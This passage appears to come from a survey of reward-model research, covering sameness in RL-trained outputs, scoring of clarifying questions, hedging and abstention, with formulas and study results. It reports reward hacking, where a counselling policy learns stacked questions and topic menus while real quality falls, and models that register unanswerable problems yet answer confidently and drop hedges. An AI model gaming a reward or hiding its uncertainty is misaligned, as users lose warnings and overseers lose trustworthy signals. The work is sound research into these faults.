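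The evidence that reward models do worse where people disagree is also mixed. On the 120 answers with the most varied ratings, the models' average correlation was 0.29, close to the 0.33 for the full set. It fell to −0.07 for the 30 most disputed answers, but a correlation based on 30 answers can easily be off by 0.35 in either direction. With another measure of disagreement, the correlation for the 30 most disputed answers was 0.38.

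For comparisons, the study measures disagreement in a way that mixes up ties and splits:

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half of the tie votes) / all votes

The 25 tie votes for "red" and "green" give 1 − 12.5/25, or 0.5, as do the votes on the sneaker replies, with 12 for each side and one tie. A set of "high-disagreement" pairs can therefore include pairs on which everyone agreed that neither answer was better. Entropy, which measures how widely votes are spread over the options, avoids this problem because it is 0 for the colours and about 1.2 bits for the sneakers. Jiang and colleagues used entropy to find disputed ratings, but not to select the disputed pairs for their main results.

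### How a small gap becomes a large preference

Small errors in the scores of tied answers would do little harm if the policy changed only in proportion to them. Under the drift penalty it changes exponentially. Once the policy is the best one possible, moving a little probability from answer B to answer A can't improve the balance of reward and penalty. For any two answers, this requires

r(A) − β · log( π(A) / π₀(A) ) = r(B) − β · log( π(B) / π₀(B) )

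Rearranging gives the ratio of their probabilities:

π(A) / π(B) = ( π₀(A) / π₀(B) ) · e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Since this holds for every pair, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its score, π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a landlord, and the reward model scores the river 0.5 higher. Given that gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 62 percent of people prefer the river. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes about the river e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the landlord. With β = 0.05, which Malik and colleagues used in their reinforcement learning runs, the ratio is about 22,000. The two metaphors would appear in the same proportion as people prefer them, 62 to 38, only with β = 1.

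To keep the ratio below 2 to 1 with β = 0.1, the reward model would have to score the two metaphors within 0.07 of each other. It would then predict that between 48 and 52 percent of people prefer each one, and preference data are rarely that precise. If people are evenly divided and 25 of them vote, the recorded share will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A reward model that fitted such an error exactly would score the metaphors about 0.4 apart, making one more than 50 times as likely as the other. Reward models average out some of this noise by learning from many similar prompts, but most datasets have far fewer than 25 votes per pair.

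Passing the Ties test doesn't prevent the problem. Reward model X met both conditions on the rainbow prompt. But if the three correct colours start out equally likely and β is 0.1, red still makes up 88 percent of the best policy's correct answers, green 12 percent and indigo about 0.03 percent. Raising β to 1 would bring the shares to 44, 36 and 20 percent, but the stronger penalty would also leave wrong answers more likely. If brown started out as likely as red, it would end up only 8 times less likely than red, instead of more than a billion times less likely.

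A developer can get varied correct answers and few wrong ones only if the margin is much larger than the spread. If all the answers start out equally likely, the margin must be about ten times the spread to keep the correct ones within a ratio of 2 to 1 and make every wrong one at least 1,000 times rarer. The Ties test compares the right two quantities, but it requires only that the margin be larger than the spread.

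These calculations describe the best possible policy, and real training usually stops before reaching it. They also assume that the answers start out equally probable, which is rarely true. If two answers have equal scores, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so training with even a perfect reward model would preserve any lack of variety in the starting model.

Some gaps between equally good answers are also systematic. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank answers from their own model family higher than other reward models did. Developers still have a good reason to build the reward model and the policy from the same family, because in the paper's experiments, reward models from another family produced worse policies despite scoring higher on the benchmark. A reward model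 from the policy's own family may therefore reward phrasing the policy already tends to use.

### Sameness in finished models

Jiang and colleagues found a great deal of repetition in finished models' answers. They had 25 language models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, with settings that allow considerable randomness. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. When the prompt asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, one about a river and the other about a weaver.

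Asking a different model added little variety. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from an average of about eight models. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Even with min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety, and a much higher randomness setting, 61 percent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

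It is hard to tell how much of this similarity is excessive. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs aren't a matched baseline. It would be better to compare the models' answers with 50 people's answers to the same prompt. The identical mottos and the many river metaphors are easier to interpret, since the requests left so much room for other answers.

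The study doesn't establish why the answers are so similar. Exponential weighting could partly explain the similarity, because a slight preference for rivers shared by several companies' reward models would push all their policies in the same direction. But the models may also have learned from much of the same text, including text written by other chatbots. Measuring each model's variety before and after reinforcement learning would show how much the reward contributed.

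Even an accurate reward might contribute to making answers more alike. Predictable answers tended to get higher human ratings, so a reward model that learned the average rating well would tend to favour them. Raters saw each answer alone or next to one alternative, so they could reasonably give a river metaphor a 5 without knowing that many other answers used it too.

### Rewarding variety

Because variety is a property of a set of answers, a reward model that scores one answer at a time can't measure it. One remedy is to add a bonus for spreading probability over more answers. If the bonus is α times the entropy of the policy's answers, the best policy becomes proportional to

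π₀(y)^(β/(α+β)) · e^(r(y)/(α+β))

With α and β both equal to 0.1, a gap of 0.5 makes the river 12 times as likely as the landlord, instead of 148 times. The bonus also reduces imbalances inherited from the starting model. If the starting model makes the river 9 times as likely as the landlord and the two answers score equally, the river ends up 3 times as likely. Increasing β alone would leave the ratio at 9 to 1.

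However, this bonus counts every different wording as a different answer, so a policy could earn it by writing about the river in 50 ways. Jiang and colleagues found that models already express the same idea in different words. A reward for varied ideas would have to group answers by meaning first, and would depend on how well the grouping worked.

Researchers have also tried changing the training data, the training algorithm, the prompt and the way a trained model samples its answers. Jiang and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* changes the training stage, and *Diverse, Not Short* selects training data for diversity while controlling for length. Jiang and colleagues argue that training needs to change because sampling methods leave users to find and adjust the right settings. They add that min-p, a sampling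 method, works less well on questions with definite answers.

Another possibility is to cap the reward by replacing the score r with the smaller of r and a threshold c. The river and the landlord would then earn the same reward if both scored above c. However, scores have no fixed zero, so each prompt would need its own threshold, perhaps based on the scores of a few reference answers. The cap would also remove the incentive to write an excellent metaphor instead of a decent one.

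Any reward for variety also has to depend on the prompt. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, more varied answers mean more wrong ones. A developer could apply the bonus only to prompts with several good answers, or only to answers that pass a quality check. In the rainbow example, the quality check would allow a bonus for saying "indigo" more often but not for saying "brown".

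## Scoring replies to ambiguous requests

An ambiguous request differs from an open-ended one, such as a request for a colour of the rainbow, because an answer that is right for one user can be wrong for another. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. A chatbot could guess that the user means the latest film and name Quvenzhané Wallis. It could cover all three films by adding Aileen Quinn for 1982 and Alicia Morton for 1999. Or it could ask which film the user means, which delays the answer but allows a short and correct one in the next message.

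### Why annotators may prefer a guess

Annotators usually judge only the next message in a conversation, so they see the answer in a guess but not the answer that a clarifying question would lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators therefore favour complete answers that assume one interpretation of the request, and that this helps explain why chatbots so often answer without asking.

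Annotators who didn't write the request have another reason to favour the guess. They may have no particular film in mind, so they check whether Wallis played Annie, find that she did, and mark the reply as correct. A user who meant the 1982 film would notice the mistake. Even if annotators imagine different films, the training loss can favour the majority's reading over a reply that serves everyone, as it did with responses A, B and C.

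### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose double-turn preferences, which let the conversation continue before anyone judges it:

1. The language model writes several candidate replies to the request. In the experiments these were six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Users who each have their own reading in mind respond to every clarifying question.
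3. The model reads each response and gives that user an answer.
4. Each user checks whether the answer matches the one they expected. They check the direct answer in the same way, without the extra exchange.
5. The share of satisfied users becomes the candidate's score, and the candidate with the higher score wins each comparison. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three users ask who was in Annie, and each means a different film. A direct answer that guesses the film satisfies one of them. Asking "Which film do you mean?" satisfies all three, provided the model can give the cast of each film, so this question is preferred to the direct answer. Asking "Do you mean a film or the stage musical?" gets the same reply from all three users, so the model still has to guess the film and satisfies only one of them. This ties with the direct answer, and the direct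 answer is preferred in a tie.

The users in these exchanges were simulated. The researchers took existing datasets in which annotators had recorded different answers to the same question, and created one user for each answer. A trained language model played the users during training, and GPT-4 played them in the final test. The researchers used the labels to train the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model could learn from the same labels, but it would have to predict from the wording of a question alone how well the rest of the conversation would go.

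The test used AmbigQA, a set of real Google searches for which annotators listed the possible readings and their answers. It contained 788 unambiguous questions and 1,172 ambiguous ones, with an average of 3.7 answers each. The researchers first taught three small language models to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further to prefer the better questions. One version used a reward model trained on 3.8 million ordinary preferences to pick the better question, and the other used double-turn labels. The results are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of expected answers a system gives with the share of its answers that are correct.

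| Language model | Before preference training | Ordinary reward model | Double-turn labels | Gain over reward model, unambiguous | Gain over reward model, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

Double-turn labels beat the ordinary reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points overall, which Zhang, Knox and Choi describe as a gain of 4 to 5 percent. The gain was larger on the unambiguous questions, even though these should need no clarification. The researchers suggest that an exchange with the user can help a model find the right answer even to a clear question. The simulated users may also have given hints, because GPT-4 had access to the expected answer when it wrote their responses. The researchers discarded responses that contained the answer, but a response can narrow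 the possibilities without stating it. Real users who ask who played Annie don't know the answer, so they can't give such hints.

All the systems in the table always ask, so the experiment shows which labels pick out better questions, not how often annotators prefer a guess to a question. The researchers also trained models that could choose between asking and answering, and these asked about 56 to 61 percent of the time. They scored between 24.3 and 29.1, better than models that always answered directly but worse than those that always asked. The Llama 2 version's choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly, which is closer to what the labels reward.

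This method is practical for short factual answers because a program can compare them with an answer key. *Let Me Clarify* (2026), a paper on subjective attributes, notes that these have no ground truth for checking a clarification. A user who asks whether it is better to be feared or loved could say which position they are in, but somebody would still have to judge whether the advice was good. The experiments also allowed only one clarifying question and had no option to answer several interpretations at once.

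### What a question costs

Double-turn labels put almost no penalty on asking a clarifying question. The question is preferred to a direct answer if it satisfies even one more simulated user. Each distinct answer has one simulated user, so an interpretation that one person in a hundred intends counts as much as the most common one.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on both questions and long answers:

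reward = accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for each question, and β is the penalty for each word. Suppose α is 20, β is 0.1, and three users each mean a different Annie film. A name is two words long, and a list of all three names with their years is 12 words long. The last column shows what happens if the users want a 200-word review of their film instead of a name.

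| Reply | Average accuracy | Reward when users want a name | Reward when users want a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess one film | 33.3 | 33.1 | 13.3 |
| Ask, then answer | 100 | 79.8 | 60.0 |
| Answer for all three films | 100 | 98.8 | 40.0 |

Asking beats guessing in both cases, and would do so with any penalty for asking below 66.7 points. The list is best when the answers are short, but three reviews take so long to read that asking first is better.

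Guessing becomes the better choice when one reading is likely enough, which under this scoring means that more than 80 percent of users have the 2014 film in mind. The question would still score higher with double-turn labels, because they count each film once. Asking also loses its advantage if the model can't use the user's reply. If it then gave only half of the users the right name, the question would score 29.8, less than the guess.

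Berant and colleagues include α and β in the model's input, so a single policy can ask more often when the penalty for questions is low and list more readings when the penalty for words is low. In a single conversation, a guess that happens to be right earns full accuracy without the penalty for a question, so guessing looks like the best strategy. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses during training, they averaged the reward over all readings before deciding which strategy to reinforce. The trained policy earned higher rewards, gave more accurate answers, and adapted to penalties it hadn't seen in training. But like Zhang, Knox and Choi, they treated all readings as equally likely.

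Someone still has to set the two costs. A driver listening to a voice assistant may prefer a question to a long list, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring the costs from users' preferences, but leave this to future work. An ordinary reward model is not given either cost, so its scores reflect whatever balance its annotators struck.

### How LLM judges score lists and questions

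LLM judges appear to favour answering several readings of a request over asking for clarification. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues took replies to underspecified requests from CoCoNot and used GPT-4o to separate those that gave several answers from those that asked for clarification. An LLM judge, scoring each reply individually, gave those with several answers an average of 8.48 out of 10 and those that asked for clarification an average of 6.94.

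This preference can be reasonable. If a user asks for the population of Cambridge or the cast of Annie, a list of answers is more useful than a question. Preferring a list would be a mistake when each answer would be long, or when the user would have to act on the right one. The averages don't separate these cases. They also come from two different groups of replies, which may also have differed in quality.

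The researchers then looked at WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores replies to real users' requests. They used a distributional reward model to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people, and judged eight of them to be underspecified. In six of those eight cases, one of the chatbots asked for clarification instead of answering, and its reply lost in five of them.

Six cases are too few to establish a bias. If every comparison were a coin toss, clarifying replies would lose at least five of the six about 11 percent of the time. These prompts were also unusually divisive. Still, both results point in the same direction, and a developer who chose a chatbot by such scores could end up with one that asks fewer clarifying questions.

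### Models that recognise ambiguity but rarely ask

Su and Cardie tested whether chatbots fail to ask for clarification because they don't notice the ambiguity. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked directly whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified between 60 and 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the same models had to answer the questions instead, even those that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

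The gap is large, but two details of the study make it harder to interpret. Many models also labeled clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill may be a tendency to apply that label whenever someone raises the possibility. The study also sorted replies into answers, questions and refusals, so a reply that named all three Annies would count as an answer. Models that rarely asked were therefore not necessarily guessing in every other case.

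Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training that rewards replies people rate as helpful. This fits Zhang, Knox and Choi's explanation, but the study compared finished models and didn't vary their training. Its models were also fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Newer models still tend to answer before asking for clarification. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in conversations with a simulated user who had one interpretation in mind and corrected any wrong assumption. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88. Both rarely asked repeated or irrelevant questions. Only about three in ten conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions.

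### Rewarding every valid reading

If a list is often the best reply, a developer can reward it directly. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small language model to write up to five readings of a request, each with its own answer. In one request to a film database, for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers.

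The reward compares the model's answers with a set of valid ones and adds up how similar the best-matching pairs are. For an ambiguous request, it divides this total by the number of valid answers, which gives recall, the share of valid answers that the model found. For an unambiguous request, it divides by the number of answers the model gave, which gives precision, the share of the model's answers that were correct. Adding answers for unnecessary interpretations therefore lowers the reward. Training needs only the valid answers, not examples of good clarifying questions.

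On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the trained model found 78 percent of the valid answers, compared with 62 percent when the researchers only prompted the same model to list possible readings of each question. It found every valid answer to 61 percent of these questions, up from 46 percent. On unambiguous questions, it included the right answer 91 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of its answers were correct, the same as before training, so it was giving roughly two answers to questions that needed one.

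The reward itself helps explain these extra answers. On ambiguous requests, recall doesn't fall when the model adds a wrong reading, so the model can list five at no cost. The mixture of training examples also matters. Suppose a model can't tell whether a request has one valid answer or two, and let p be the probability that it has two. If it knows both possible answers, the expected rewards are

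two answers: p + (1 − p)/2

one answer: p/2 + (1 − p)

Giving two answers earns a higher expected score than giving one when a question is more likely than not to be ambiguous. Only about 11 percent of the original training questions were ambiguous. The researchers thought these rarer, harder examples needed a stronger training signal, so they repeated them until they outnumbered the others three to one. At that ratio, a model that can't tell which questions are ambiguous would average 0.875 by always giving two answers and 0.625 by always giving one. At the original ratio, the averages would be 0.56 and 0.94. Even after rebalancing, a model trained to imitate the recorded answers usually gave just one answer, and it found every valid answer to only 20 percent of ambiguous questions.

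The model did better on database requests, where running a query shows exactly whether it is right. On unambiguous requests, 75 percent of its answers were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving extra readings is better than guessing wrong without mentioning the ambiguity. That is reasonable if the extra readings are real interpretations of the request, but on the passage questions the model sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as a reading and "Unknown" as its answer. Some training examples accepted "Unknown" as valid, so the model could be rewarded for an entry that gave the user no information.

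### Counting the cost of the whole conversation

Telling a model to ask more questions can also cause problems. Dutta and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 three sets of instructions and compared the resulting conversations on AmbigQA. The score for irrelevant questions gives more weight to those asked after the user has made their meaning clearer.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Final accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions, weighted | Conversations with no fault |
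|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Revised after a review of past mistakes | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The instruction to ask prevented about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of conversations and did not make the final answers more accurate. In some conversations, GPT-5.4 worked out what the user meant and still asked for confirmation, and in others it kept raising finer distinctions on a point the user had already settled. The same instruction worked better for drawing charts, where the share of conversations with no fault rose from 19.9 to 29.6 percent, because a table of data leaves less to ask about than an open question does.

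Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, combine these costs in one score for the whole conversation:

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the assistant identifies the user's hidden meaning and 0 otherwise. The reward falls as the assistant writes more text. The benchmark also penalizes behavior such as asking questions that don't address the ambiguity or that come after the meaning is clear. It also calculates regret, which is how far the assistant's reward falls below that of a planning program that is given the possible meanings and the useful questions.

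A model's reward depends on more than how often it identifies the right meaning. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 and 79 percent of conversations, but Llama averaged 2.1 questions and GPT-4.1 only 1.2. After deductions, Llama's reward was 0.80 − 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.44, while GPT-4.1's was 0.79 − 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.66. Another model, K2-V2, asked almost no questions and did worse than both, identifying the right meaning only 39 percent of the time.

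K2-Think V2 had the lowest score, −4.24, although it succeeded in 74 percent of conversations. It asked an average of 4.1 questions, but nearly all of the loss came from the amount of text it wrote, so its score is less informative about the effect of asking questions. With a smaller penalty for text, the same conversations could have earned a positive reward.

These results came from cooperative simulated users. When Ta and colleagues made the users vague, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked an average of 2.0 questions instead of 1.1, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.43. With users who contradicted themselves, the reward fell to 0.40. Labels based on cooperative simulated users, like those in the double-turn experiments, probably overstate how much asking would help with real people, who may also give up.

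The scoring methods also differ on replies that list several answers. Dutta and colleagues treat each answer as a separate assumption, so they would count two of the three Annies against the reply. The LLM judge in *Diverging Preferences* gave such replies a higher average score. The choice of benchmark therefore partly determines which kind of reply scores best.

### Rewards that produce needless questions

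Rewarding a model for good clarifying questions can encourage it to ask too many. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to handle bookings. They rewarded it for asking a clarifying question in the required format and for the question's quality, as rated by an LLM judge, but not for completing the booking. Success still rose from 26 to 46 percent, and conversations shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. The model evidently didn't ask too many questions in this test, but most of the training requests needed clarification. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, so a model could learn to ask long or repetitive ones elsewhere.

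A reward model trained on human preferences can cause the same problem, even though annotators are supposed to favour guesses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studied a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies in counselling conversations. As training continued, the policy's reward rose steadily, but its score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 out of 6, then fell to 3.37.

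By the end, the policy often asked several questions at once or offered a list of topics to choose from. One patient said that meeting their wife after a dental appointment and having ice cream had made them smile. The policy asked what she had been like "on that first date", then whether the patient would rather talk about family or something else. Psychologists may well prefer replies that include a good question, since getting people to talk is part of their work. The policy seems to have learned to ask more questions without learning when a question would help.

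The evidence that the policy stacks questions is weaker than the evidence that its quality fell. A language model was instructed to search the policy's replies for bad habits, with stacked questions given as a typical example, so it was likely to find them. The decline on the benchmark doesn't depend on that search, and three different LLM judges agreed that it occurred.

Letting the conversation continue didn't solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues trained the policy on up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded the average score. Stacked questions and menus appeared again, and quality still peaked and then fell. The reward model could see the earlier exchanges, but it still scored each reply by how much a psychologist would like it. Double-turn labels are instead based on whether the question led to the right answer, which is hard to judge in counselling because there is no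 answer key. Subtracting half a point for each bad habit worked better, and the policy finished at 3.80. Adding about 15,000 examples of the bad habits to the reward model's training data did not prevent the decline, because the policy developed mostly different ones.

Other researchers try to teach models how much to ask from the start. *ICR* (2025), a paper on conversational search, builds preference pairs in which the rejected version asks for too much detail, stops asking too soon or combines two questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions about software tasks if the missing information affects success and the user is likely to know it. Its small model matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions.

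How often a model should ask clarifying questions also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Ta and colleagues note that an extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high. A question would only annoy someone asking about Annie, but it could protect a dog from the wrong dose of prednisone. A fixed penalty for every question would therefore be too low for the first user or too high for the second.

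## Scoring doubt, hedging and refusal to answer

A clarifying question helps only if the user has the missing information. When the system doesn't know the answer, or nobody does, a good reply says so, and a reward model has to score that reply against others that sound more certain.

### Doubt held, doubt stated and no answer at all

Suppose a chatbot names Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania in six attempts out of ten and other cities in the rest. The chatbot is in doubt in the sense that its answer varies, even if each reply is a flat "It's Nouakchott" or "It's Atar". A reply that begins "I'm not sure, but maybe" expresses doubt, whether or not the answer varies. The question "Who is the king of Mauritania?" has no answer because Mauritania is a republic, and a good reply would say so without hedging.

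A reward model can detect stated doubt from the wording of an answer, but it can't measure how much the policy's answers vary. It can recognise an unanswerable question only if it has learned the relevant facts.

A model's uncertainty often doesn't show in its reply. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such models expressed more uncertainty in their working than in their final answers, which were still definite.

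### An order for hedged answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose that a reward model capable of judging the answers should rank them like this:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A hedge therefore lowers the score of a correct answer and raises the score of a wrong one. How often a policy should hedge depends on the size of the gaps. Let p be the chance that the answer is correct, a the points a hedge costs if it is, and g the points a hedge saves if it isn't. Hedging earns more on average when

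(1 − p) · g > p · a, which means p < g / (a + g)

If a and g are equal, the policy should hedge whenever it is less than 50 percent sure. If g is three times a, it should hedge whenever it is less than 75 percent sure.

This ordering suits questions with known answers but works badly when no direct answer is warranted. If someone eventually proves that P does not equal NP, a chatbot that flatly asserted this in 2026 would rank above one that hedged, even though the hedged reply better fit the evidence at the time. Mauritania has no king, so any name given for one is wrong, and the ordering can only put a hedged name above a flat one. It omits the best replies to these two questions, which are to explain why the first can't yet be answered and to correct the premise of the second. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their study covers tasks with checkable answers.

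### How heavily reward models penalise hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant on questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain") scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Given the gap between plain and hedged statements, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 99.7 percent of people would prefer the plain one.

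The human preferences used to train that model showed a much weaker bias against hedging. In its training datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of chosen texts and 5.02 percent of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones, which would fit a score gap of roughly 0.2 instead of 5.89. They also chose emphatic texts slightly less often than plain ones, so they were biased against doubt but not in favour of emphasis. The model may have exaggerated the bias partly because the test replies were very short, which left little to score except the phrasing.

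Some penalty for hedging could be reasonable if a reward model can't check the answer itself. When Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models from 2023, hedged answers were right 32 percent of the time and emphatic ones 53 percent, so a hedge was some evidence of a mistake. But when the score becomes a training target, a policy can drop the hedge without correcting the answer, and the user then loses the warning.

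People do treat hedges as warnings. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, players relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90 percent of the time and looked up most hedged ones. When hedges appeared only on wrong answers, players made the right decision in 97 percent of rounds. Another group saw five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. These players made the right decision in 76 percent of those rounds and in only 86 percent of later rounds, after the wording had become reliable again.

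Zhou and colleagues' comparison of preference data didn't hold the content fixed, so annotators may have rejected some hedged texts because their content was worse. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to otherwise identical answers. They tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one, on four sets of questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, except that the Allen AI model did the opposite on one set. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the models scored it above a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average.

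| Reward model | Prefers the hedged version of a wrong answer | After the fix | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |

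The OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five, lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because its accuracy was already near chance on some of the questions. In the stronger models, the penalty hardly depended on whether the model could tell which answer was correct. Skywork Llama 8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer in 93 to 100 percent of cases when it had ranked the answers correctly, and in 87 to 100 percent when it hadn't.

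### Removing a direction from the activations

The columns marked "after the fix" come from a change that requires no retraining. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states for hedged answers and for direct ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction d that separates hedged wording from direct wording. They then removed that direction from each new hidden state h:

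h′ = h − α · (d · h) · d

The product d · h gives the size of the hidden state's component along the direction. The formula removes all of that component when α = 1 and half of it when α = 0.5. The final layer then computes the score from h′.

The models now lost almost no accuracy on hedged correct answers, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 percent. Their scores also depended more on whether they could judge the answers correctly. Averaged over the four sets, the five models now preferred the direct version of a correct answer 59 to 72 percent of the time when they had ranked the answers correctly, and 33 to 48 percent of the time when they hadn't.

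This is still far from the proposed ordering, under which a hedged wrong answer would always beat a direct wrong one, rather than 46 to 70 percent of the time. The fix mostly removes a bias and can't supply knowledge the reward model lacks. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether one would learn to hedge when it is likely to be wrong or just start every answer with the same phrase.

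They tried a similar fix for stated confidence. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer, found which label the reward model preferred, and measured how well that label tracked whether the model had picked the correct answer. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when they fully removed the direction. For Skywork Llama 8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 with full removal but stayed at 0.35 when they removed half. In that model, the preferred label evidently contained useful information as well as bias. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose how much of the direction to remove.

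### Rewards that depend on stated confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same bias by attaching random confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when annotators had rejected the response.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model on copies of each response with high and low confidence scores. The loss favours high confidence on the response that annotators chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score:

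reward = r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If m is 1, a response that scores 2 and states 90 percent confidence earns 2.8, while one that scores 0 with the same confidence earns −0.8. With a stated confidence of 20 percent, the weaker response would have earned 0.6.

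After ordinary reinforcement learning, a small Llama model had an average gap of 0.17 between its stated confidence and its share of correct answers on a set of common-sense questions. The gap was 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted reward, while accuracy stayed at 76 to 77 percent. On school mathematics, when the model had to answer without writing out its working, it was right about one time in ten, and the gap remained at 0.80 or more with either the retrained reward model or the adjusted reward.

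The reward adjustment mostly lowered the model's overall confidence to about the right level. The chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.58 both before and after the adjustment, and random guessing would give 0.5. A model that is right 77 percent of the time could close the gap between confidence and accuracy by stating 77 percent confidence on every question, but that wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

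Both remedies rely on a preference label or a reward score in place of a correctness check, so they can be used on open-ended prompts without an answer key. But if the reward model scores a fluent fabrication above average, that answer can earn extra reward for high confidence.

### The three-way reward

With an answer key, a developer can reward abstention directly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the system has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. That is more than 0 when

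p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 3 for a wrong answer, the system should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. At 80 percent, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and at 70 percent it loses an average of 0.2. The threshold is 50 percent when λ is 1 and about 91 percent when λ is 10. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input.

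Ordinary training on checkable tasks sets λ to 0, as do many benchmarks, so a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that blind guessing on a test with four options earns an average of a quarter of a point per question, while declining to answer earns nothing.

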